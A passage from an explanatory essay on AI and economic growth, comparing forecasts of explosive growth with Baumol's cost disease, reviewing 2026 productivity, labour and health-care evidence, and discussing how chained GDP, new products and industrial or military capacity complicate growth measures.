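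Davidson and colleagues find that growth explodes if the feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as automation advances fast enough.

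The six-year result depends in large part on that last condition. It shows that a small amount of automation outside software may be enough to set off explosive growth, provided that automation then continues. If people kept 95% of the work outside software for ever, weak links in those sectors would eventually limit growth. Jones and Tonetti address whether automation would continue with rates of 1.7% or 4% a year.

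Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives better software about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating AI progress on its own, better chip technology 65% and the production of more chips 80%. These odds are rough judgements and assume that AI can already do the research. Software improvement needs no factories and is the fastest of these feedback loops, but it is also the least likely to keep going.

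### AI research with fixed staff and chips

Tadepalli's model of that software loop, described earlier, applies the cost disease to AI research itself. Progress accelerates permanently in 49% of simulations, and the tasks left to humans are usually not what limits it most. In 80% of simulations, efficiency (the work AI gets out of each chip) has a lower return than the range of tasks AI can do.

Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks. METR measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person needs to complete it, and tracks the length at which the best models succeed half the time. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks. The resulting return is high,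 at 3.45, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

The Pareto assumption favors the optimistic view because it implies that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, so a model that can do a week's work will eventually do a year's. If some research tasks are hard for other reasons, such as judging which questions are worth asking, the human share of tasks may stop shrinking, and weak links would again limit growth.

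The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Published estimates of how fast efficiency has improved differ by a factor of ten, so this input is the largest source of uncertainty. When the simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency improves, none of the slowest fifth leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

A return of 1.07 would also produce a very gradual explosion. In Tadepalli's model, each 1% increase in cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of AI technology by a percentage equal to the lower return minus one, here 0.07%. Doubling all the research ever done would then speed up progress by only 5%. With a return of 2, the same doubling would make progress twice as fast. The 49% therefore includes both cases in which progress would accelerate dramatically and cases in which the acceleration would be barely noticeable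 for a long time.

The model leaves out possible shortages of the chips needed for experiments and training, which would lower the true odds of an explosion. It also assumes that companies stop buying chips, so the odds are higher if they continue.

### The assumption that matters most

The table sets the forecasts side by side. Tadepalli's last column refers to AI progress and the others to economic growth.

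| | σ between tasks | Speed of automation | Tasks never automated | Peak growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | None, a vanishing share, or 3% | 2.5% by 2075, then depends on the last tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 0.3 | 4% a year at first | The same three cases | Nearly 10% by 2040, infinite before 2060 unless 3% remain |
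| Bayesian Investor | Stops mattering | General-purpose robots by about 2030 | None that growth needs | At least 30% by 2040 |
| Davidson (2021) | Several models | Essentially all tasks | None | Above 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Several models | Most or all tasks, quickly | Few or none | Above 30% |
| Korinek and Suh | Below one | All tasks in 5 or 20 years, or never | None, or the most complex | Depends on scenario |
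| Epoch AI | User's choice | Follows computing power | None in the end | Depends on settings |
| Davidson and colleagues | No single value | All software research at once | 95% outside software in the simple case | Infinite within six years |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | Follows the length of tasks AI can do | A vanishing share | Accelerates in 49% of simulations |

The forecasts differ much more in the speed of automation than in σ. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling on output rises by about x/(1 − σ) a year, as shown earlier. The next table applies this formula to the historical rate, the computer industry's rate and a rate of 20%, at which firms automate half of the remaining tasks every three and a half years.

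| σ | x = 1.7% | x = 4% | x = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 5.7% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 8.0% | 40% |

Moving down a column multiplies growth by 1.6, while moving across a row multiplies it by about 12. If automation stalls, σ becomes decisive again because it determines how far output can rise while some tasks remain unautomated.

Permanent human tasks limit growth less in the short run than the argument about them suggests. Suppose people do 19% of all tasks today, as ChatGPT's estimates imply, and will always keep 3%. With σ = 0.3, that decline raises the ceiling on output about 14-fold. If the human share falls at x = 20% a year, the decline takes nine years, with annual growth near 29% if the economy can build enough machines. At x = 1.7%, it takes more than a century. The cost disease eventually limits growth in both cases, but in the faster one most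 people alive today would first see an economic transformation.

Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's framework and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around the end of the decade, while the slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems now transfer what they learn from one task to another, that this began only about a decade ago, and that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show it. On this view, robot software mainly needs more data and computing power, and the remaining work on robots is ordinary hardware engineering. That would leave weak links such as energy.

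This criticism of extrapolating from the past is fair, but the evidence for it comes mostly from tests of software and reasoning. Bayesian Investor claims that the same trend will carry over to physical tasks, and the step from fast-improving office assistants to 30% growth depends on that claim.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Knowing when human-level AI will arrive would therefore not settle how fast the economy will grow, which also depends on firms reorganising, regulators agreeing and manufacturers building robots. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies nine published growth estimates to American GDP up to 2035 and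 puts the gap between them at a quadrillion dollars, roughly thirty times the country's current annual output.

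## What has been observed as AI spreads

The forecasts in the last section differ mostly in how fast machines take over human tasks. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so there is now a short record to compare them with, but most of it fits the slow forecasts about as well as the fast ones.

### What both sides expect at first

On the weak-links view, if AI does a growing minority of tasks and people do the rest, automated work should get cheaper and take a falling share of spending. Workers should move towards jobs that are hard to automate, and total growth should rise only modestly.

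Someone who expects explosive growth can agree with nearly all of this for the first few years. If AI makes bookkeeping cheap, bookkeepers will look for other work whether or not robots learn to wire houses a decade later. The exception is the share of spending that goes to what AI makes cheaper, which would rise if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were above one.

The main disagreement is about how much automation it takes before growth speeds up. According to Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, Epoch AI's models predict growth above 20% a year once AI automates roughly 30% of tasks. Growth of only 2% or 3% at that level of automation would contradict the prediction. The United States is probably far from that level. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most firms use AI lightly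 or not at all.

A few years of partial adoption also can't reveal the long-run ceiling on output. Suppose AI became perfect at 5% of all work over five years, and output in the remaining tasks stayed the same. By the earlier formula, total output would end up 2% higher with σ at 0.3 and 5% higher with σ at 0.5. The difference is about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, which many other things could cause. If AI became perfect at 95% of work, output would be 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3 and 20 times as high with σ at 0.5. Early figures also can't show whether machines will ever take over the last tasks.

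### Productivity and growth in 2026

American businesses outside farming produced 2.4% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour grew about 1.2% from the previous quarter, which is an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The bureau first estimated that annual rate at 3.6%, so it is better not to read much into a single quarter.

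| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% |
| 2019–26 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Productivity growth has clearly risen since the 2010s, but only back to its postwar average.

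AI probably did not cause the recovery. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates it to mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. Carollo and colleagues likewise think that most of the pickup predates generative AI, and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. If AI were responsible for the whole acceleration that Syverson measures, from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, output per person after a decade would be 7% higher than without AI. That gain would be large, but smaller than the one that came with the computer boom of the 1990s.

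Comparing industries hasn't settled whether AI caused the acceleration in productivity. Syverson found that industries where more firms use AI had contributed more to it, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. The link is weak largely because of retail, where productivity sped up a lot although few firms use AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky. Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, though it did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*).

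Measured productivity may understate AI's effect. When a company pays staff to reorganise its work around AI, national accountants record the cost but usually not the value of the new organisation. Measured productivity is then too low at first and too high later, when the company benefits from an investment the accounts left out. In earlier work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, Syverson found that this early understatement can last well over a decade.

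### Building AI and using it

Companies can raise GDP by building data centres even if the computers inside don't help anyone get more work done. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and on computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that investment in information processing equipment was growing at an annual rate of 37.4%.

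Yet Furman, using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, estimates that the data-centre boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total since mid-2024. This is because GDP counts only what the country produces. If a company imports servers for $100 million, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related investment and imports also roughly cancelled out in the third quarter alone.

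Furman adds that rising technology shares have made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6% of GDP. The boom has also pushed up interest rates, making other things harder to finance. Private investment excluding data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

None of this includes gains from using AI. Furman believes they have begun, but says they are small, debatable and visible only "if you squint".

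The most promising sign is in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 7.7% a year since 2010 and 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. An extra 6 percentage points of growth there would add around 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

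But the information sector also includes data centres. When companies fill them with servers, output per worker rises because each worker has more equipment. Some of this apparent gain from using AI is therefore likely to come from the building boom instead. Measuring total factor productivity (TFP), which accounts for the added equipment, would help to separate the two.

In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior managers at American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Managers reported larger productivity gains than those measured from their firms' accounts. The measured gains also seemed to come more from new products and extra demand than from cutting costs, unlike in most models of automation.

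### Prices and pay

Price indices don't yet show the expected fall in the price of automated work. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chip and software prices have risen enough to raise overall inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (August 2026) concluded that AI might eventually lower inflation but that there was no evidence of this so far.

The building boom explains part of this, since data centres compete for a limited supply of chips. Much automated work also has no market price. If an insurer uses AI instead of clerks to answer letters, the cost of answering each one may fall sharply, but the insurer doesn't sell the answers, so the saving raises its profits unless it cuts its premiums.

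Spending on AI equipment is rising as a share of GDP. Computers' share of income also rose during the boom of the late 1990s before it fell, so the current rise is consistent with the weak-links view but isn't evidence for it.

The cost disease spreads through wages, which have lately lagged behind productivity. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of output at 52.7%, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% in a year. Like the Swiss banks Hartwig studied, firms seem to be keeping much of the gain, at least for now. While that continues, hospitals and schools face less pressure to raise pay than they would if wages kept up with productivity.

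If scarce human tasks already limited output tightly, one would not expect labour's share of income to fall. In the task model, a falling share would mean that the spread of automation to new tasks is lowering the share more than cheaper machines are raising it. But profits change for many other reasons, and the labour share can change quickly.

### Where the jobs are

Health and social care is the clearest case of employment shifting towards stagnant work. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that employment in the sector has grown three to four times as fast as total employment since the end of 2023 in the United States, Britain and Japan. The sector now accounts for about 14–15% of all jobs.

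Haver Analytics attributes most of this to ageing populations and to backlogs left by the pandemic, without saying how much each contributes. American employment in health and social care grew by around 4% in 2024, and a rough calculation suggests that ageing explains only a minority of that growth. About 18% of Americans are over 65, and that share rises by about a third of a percentage point a year. If an older person needs three times as much care as a younger one, ageing raises the care needed per person by 0.5% a year, and if an older person needs five times as much, by 0.8%.

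Ageing probably matters more in Japan, where over-65s already make up over 29% of the population. Their share is rising slowly, but more of them are reaching their eighties, when people need far more care. A calculation that treats all over-65s as one group doesn't capture this. In Britain, hiring also depends heavily on government health budgets. Higher incomes and posts left unfilled after the pandemic could explain some of the rest in all three countries.

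AI probably explains very little of the shift of jobs into health care. Health care was gaining jobs for decades before chatbots existed, and few of its new nurses and carers are former programmers. The shift could still limit the economy-wide gains from AI by moving more of the workforce into jobs where AI does less.

Employment elsewhere has been weak. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American payrolls grew by 885,000 in the year to October 2026, before revisions removed 78,000 jobs from September and October. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain why firms hired so little while output grew strongly. That explanation would fit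 either view of AI, as would a temporary dip in hiring.

In a column on the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the Japanese research institute RIETI reports that AI has had small net effects on employment, with larger cuts at larger firms and a shift from routine clerical work to skilled technical roles. Those roles are often the ones where people use AI most, so workers aren't simply moving to jobs that machines can't do.

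The evidence on young workers is contradictory. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) cites research in which firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people but don't lay off more of them. But *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found in its main model that AI was associated with a shift towards younger, less educated workers.

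### When only part of a job speeds up

Soto and colleagues suggest one reason why large gains on single tasks might not produce equally large gains for a whole firm. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the firm 10% more productive if the code then waits for review.

Haver Analytics argues that hospital shortages of staff, beds and diagnostic capacity can outweigh the gains from new technology. Reading a scan faster doesn't help a patient who then has to wait for a bed.

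Governments create some bottlenecks deliberately. Silicon Continent notes that European rules still require human pilots on the flight deck, and that the EU's aviation regulator recently halted progress towards single-pilot flights on the grounds that flight-control systems were not yet smart enough. Better software can remove this kind of bottleneck only if the regulator agrees to change the rule.

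### Whether stagnant sectors are still stagnant

Official statistics show little sign that AI has begun to cure the cost disease. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown fastest in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly constant. Education and health are in the middle group. In Britain, health care productivity was still below its pre-pandemic level in 2025 on official measures, according to Haver Analytics.

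Manufacturing is no longer a "progressive" sector, Baumol's term for one with fast productivity growth. Output per hour in American factories grew by 0.1% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown by 0.3% a year since, but it fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The growth drag can therefore stay small, as it did in the 2010s, even if productivity in stagnant services does not improve.

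An improvement in only a few hospitals would barely change national figures, so clinical trials are a better place to look for early change. The questions for each trial are whether AI saved labour and whether it improved the result.

Breast-cancer screening is the most encouraging case. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a trial with more than 105,000 Swedish women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software estimated the risk and sent most scans to only one radiologist. Compared with standard screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. A 2026 follow-up found that slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, which suggests that the software wasn't making doctors miss dangerous ones.

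Using AI to read cancer screening scans saved labour and raised quality in health care, one of Baumol's standard stagnant sectors. But reading scans is only part of screening. If it made up a tenth of the cost, 44% fewer readings would cut the total cost by a little over 4%, and staff would still have to position every patient and treat the extra cancers detected.

Most doctors spend much of their time on paperwork. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. One reduced the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger saving, of about half an hour a day. These savings make doctors' days easier, but they reduce the cost of care only if doctors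 use the time to see more patients.

AI can also improve care without saving time. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an OpenAI model checked some clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, although their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. Every visit still needed a clinician, so the clinics' wage bill would keep rising with pay in the rest of the economy.

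## What a low growth rate does and does not mean

Most of the forecasts and early records of AI's effects use growth in real GDP or in productivity, which statisticians calculate from real GDP. To calculate real GDP, they have to add up things as different as shirts and haircuts. The method they use matters most when some products become far cheaper than others, which both sides expect from AI.

### How the weights work

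Real GDP growth, like the productivity growth calculated earlier, is an average of the growth rates of each product's output, weighted by the product's current share of spending. A product that becomes very cheap and takes a tiny share of spending therefore adds little to growth, however fast its output rises.

BEA's handbook, *Estimating Methods*, describes how American statisticians calculate GDP growth. They compare output in two neighbouring years, once at the first year's prices and once at the second's, and take the geometric mean of the two results. They then multiply the yearly results into a chain, so the price weights never get far out of date.

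Until 1996, US government statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, shows why they stopped. American growth in 1998 comes to 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computers were more expensive in earlier years, so each new computer adds more to measured growth when the base year is older.

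The haircut economy shows the effect of updating the weights. Suppose people spend equally on shirts and haircuts, σ is 0.5, and labour is the only input. Shirt-makers become 100 times as productive and barbers don't improve, so the price of a shirt relative to a haircut falls to a hundredth of what it was. Because σ is 0.5, the ratio of shirt spending to haircut spending falls from 1 to the square root of a hundredth, which is a tenth. Shirts' share of total spending falls from 50% to one eleventh, or about 9%.

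Workers move in the same proportions. The 9% who still make shirts produce about 18 times as many as before, and barbers, now 91% of the workforce instead of 50%, give 82% more haircuts. Real income rises by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × √(1/100))² = 3.3

| Shirt productivity | Shirts' share of spending | Shirts | Haircuts | Real income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 24% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
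| 100 | 9% | 18 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 61 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 0% | Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

However much more shirt-making improves, income cannot rise above four times its starting level. The earlier formula for perfect machines gives the same limit when workers freed by the machines move to other jobs.

At the starting prices, the hundredfold improvement raises total output tenfold. At the final prices it only doubles it. The chained figure of 3.3 lies between them because it values each gain at the prices of the time. (If the whole change happened between one year and the next, the official formula would give 4.5, so chaining works best when prices move gradually.)

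If the improvement took twenty years, shirt productivity would rise by 26% a year throughout, while growth in real income would fall from about 12% a year to about 2%. Real income would also grow by 2% a year in an economy where shirts were still half of spending and shirt productivity rose by only 4% a year. The overall growth rate alone is therefore not enough to tell these economies apart.

### Radical change with little growth

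In a 2025 essay, Coey accepted for the sake of argument that the cost disease will keep total growth low, but he rejected the conclusion economists often draw from this, that the economy will stay much as it is. His example replaces haircuts and shirts with houses and computer code, in fixed proportions as in Baumol's 1967 model, so growth approaches zero. By then code is so abundant that its price is close to zero, and it therefore has almost no weight in the growth rate.

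Coey compared this to Nordhaus's work on lighting, which became enormously cheaper without adding much to measured GDP. He would ask how many industries will follow the same pattern and how much they matter to people's lives, rather than whether total growth will stagnate.

This is a good answer to someone who looks at one year's growth late in the process and concludes that little has happened, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the cost disease limits the total gain. In the shirt example, growth fades only after real income has risen nearly fourfold, about as much as American income per person has risen since the mid-1950s, and that rise shows up in GDP as it happens. Coey recognised that cumulative growth can track living standards, but only on the assumption that people divide their budgets in the same way however rich they are. In fact, people divide their budgets differently as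 they get richer, and new products make cumulative growth an even less reliable measure of living standards.

### What the weights get right

John Wentworth argued in *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology hasn't revolutionised. Some readers replied that it should, because an extra transistor is less useful now than in 1960. Back then it might have helped to plan a moon mission, while today it might help somebody watch a video in slightly higher definition. They argued that housing deserves its large weight because people still need somewhere to live.

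The reply is that a price reflects what buyers would give for one more unit, and the eighteenth shirt is worth much less to its owner than the first. With the preferences in the example, a household would be as happy with 3.3 times its original shirts and haircuts as with 18 times the shirts and 1.8 times the haircuts. If it valued the extra shirts more, it would spend more on them, and their weight in the growth rate would have fallen less.

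Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives an extreme case in which somebody turns the oceans into orange juice. Measured at last year's prices, output would grow enormously, but the practical benefit would be free juice for people at the beach.

The price of the last unit leaves out what people gain from the earlier ones. Wentworth pointed out that the first thousand iPhones would probably have sold for far more than iPhones cost now. Chaining captures part of these gains, because it counts each increase in output at the price people paid at the time. It misses what buyers gained before statisticians added the product to the index.

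### Slow growth as a result of success

In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Vollrath goes further than Coey and treats slow growth as largely good news. American GDP per person grew by 2.25% a year in the twentieth century and by about 1% a year in the early twenty-first. Vollrath attributes at least 0.8 points of the fall to slower growth in the amount of skilled labour per person. That growth slowed partly because richer families had fewer children and women had more control over their lives. The shift from goods to services explains up to another 0.2 points.

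Services rose from about 40% of American consumer spending in 1950 to about 70% in 2017. In the chapter *Baumol's Cost Disease*, Vollrath explains the shift using lettuces and yoga classes. His example works like the earlier case of shirts and haircuts where σ is zero. As growing lettuce becomes easier, some growers become yoga teachers, and everybody gets more lettuce and more yoga classes.

Vollrath doubts that reform would reverse the shift toward services. If Americans could get the same health care for $5,000 less per person each year, they might spend much of the saving on child care, college, holidays or more health care. Services could then end up with as large a share as before.

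Success in making goods explains why labour moves into services. It doesn't make slow improvement in services desirable, and Vollrath agrees that people would be better off if health care became more productive. Duernecker and colleagues found that progress in making goods also slowed after 2007, and that part of the slowdown needs another explanation.

The physicist Richard Jones, who also has some doubts about Vollrath's conclusion, put the argument into equations in *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease*. In his model, goods output grows without limit and services output doubles, yet GDP ends up where it began. This happens because his price index applies the latest spending shares to the whole price level. GDP measured with a chained index could not fall in his economy, because output rises in both sectors, and with σ at 0.5 it would approach four times its starting value.

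### Products that did not exist before

The examples so far have a fixed list of products. When a new product appears, statisticians usually miss the difference between what its first buyers paid and the most they would have paid. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites Jerry Hausman's estimate that leaving out mobile phones overstated American telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year. Statisticians can reduce the error by asking people in surveys how much money they would want for giving up a product.

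AI itself is hard to measure for a related reason. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing in the United States grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by more than 2,000% a year. The figures differ mainly because the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94% a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the sector contributed $250 billion to GDP in 2025, similar to the revenue of American airlines.

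If all the improvement in AI had gone directly into the goods and services people buy, it would have added 4 percentage points to American growth in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound. They measure quality by benchmark scores, which may rise without making AI much more useful. They also accept that GDP has so far tracked living standards reasonably well.

They expect the gap between AI's output and its measured contribution to narrow if AI becomes a close replacement for workers. The price of AI would then depend more on what a person charges for the same job than on what last year's model cost, and might stop falling so fast. Growth that GDP does not capture now could appear in it quite suddenly.

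Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, describes a problem that better measurement can't solve. In the example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music as well. But as food becomes more plentiful, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

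If the musicians then disappeared, people would have exactly as much food as if nobody had invented the quartet, but real GDP would be lower. So GDP can depend on what an economy produced in the past, as well as on what it produces now. Trammell accepts that richer countries generally have higher GDP, and that GDP generally rises as a country gets richer. But he argues that we can't infer from this which of two possible futures would be better, because the one with more new products might have slower growth.

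For this to happen, new products have to improve more slowly than old ones, and many don't. Computer chips were once new and improved faster than almost anything else. Trammell suggests that new products could still slow growth because researchers have to divide their time among more of them and manufacturers may need years to learn how to make a new one in quantity. Both effects are plausible, but he doesn't estimate the size of either.

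The argument extends the cost disease to an economy in which machines do everything. If the machines keep inventing things that are scarce at first, people will keep shifting their spending towards whatever is still scarce. Even so, Trammell thinks full automation would most naturally bring growth far above anything in history. He expects growth to peak at about ten times today's rate, which would be close to Davidson's 30% threshold. This estimate also allows for a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human attention, holds growth down permanently.

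### Factories and weapons

Spending shares are a poor guide to what a country could build in a war. Suppose the shirts in the example were military drones. After the first hundredfold improvement, another tenfold improvement would more than triple drone output but raise real income by only 14%. Even drone output understates what the country could make, because only 9% of its workers make drones after the first improvement. If the government put half the workforce back in the factories at that point, they could make 100 times as many drones as at the start, instead of 18 times as many.

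In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) define an "industrial explosion" by the growth of factories, power plants and manufactured goods instead of GDP, with the cost disease and new products among their reasons. American farming employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and now accounts for less than 1% of GDP, though it produces far more food.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to become very fast once robots can build factories and more robots. If automated factories took two years to build as many again, and three quarters of them were used for this, their number would double about every two and a half years. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion* (2025), also measure growth by how long the number of robots takes to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of an employee on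 $50,000 a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months. This calculation applies to the first robots, because competition from later ones would reduce what a robot's work earns.

Such growth could change the balance of power even if spending on services kept GDP growth modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments might industrialise faster by forcing people to save more or by ignoring environmental rules, and that an economy able to build a thousand times as many nuclear warheads would make war more destructive.

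Kokotajlo adds in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that power can shift before growth speeds up. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, but it does show that a modest advantage in ships and weapons can matter long before it affects world output.

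Physical measures can mislead as well. A thousand times as many drones may be of little use without enough explosives, satellite links or people trained to plan an attack. Someone forecasting military strength would have to count the scarce inputs as well as the plentiful ones, and find out how quickly each country could increase its supply of the scarce ones.
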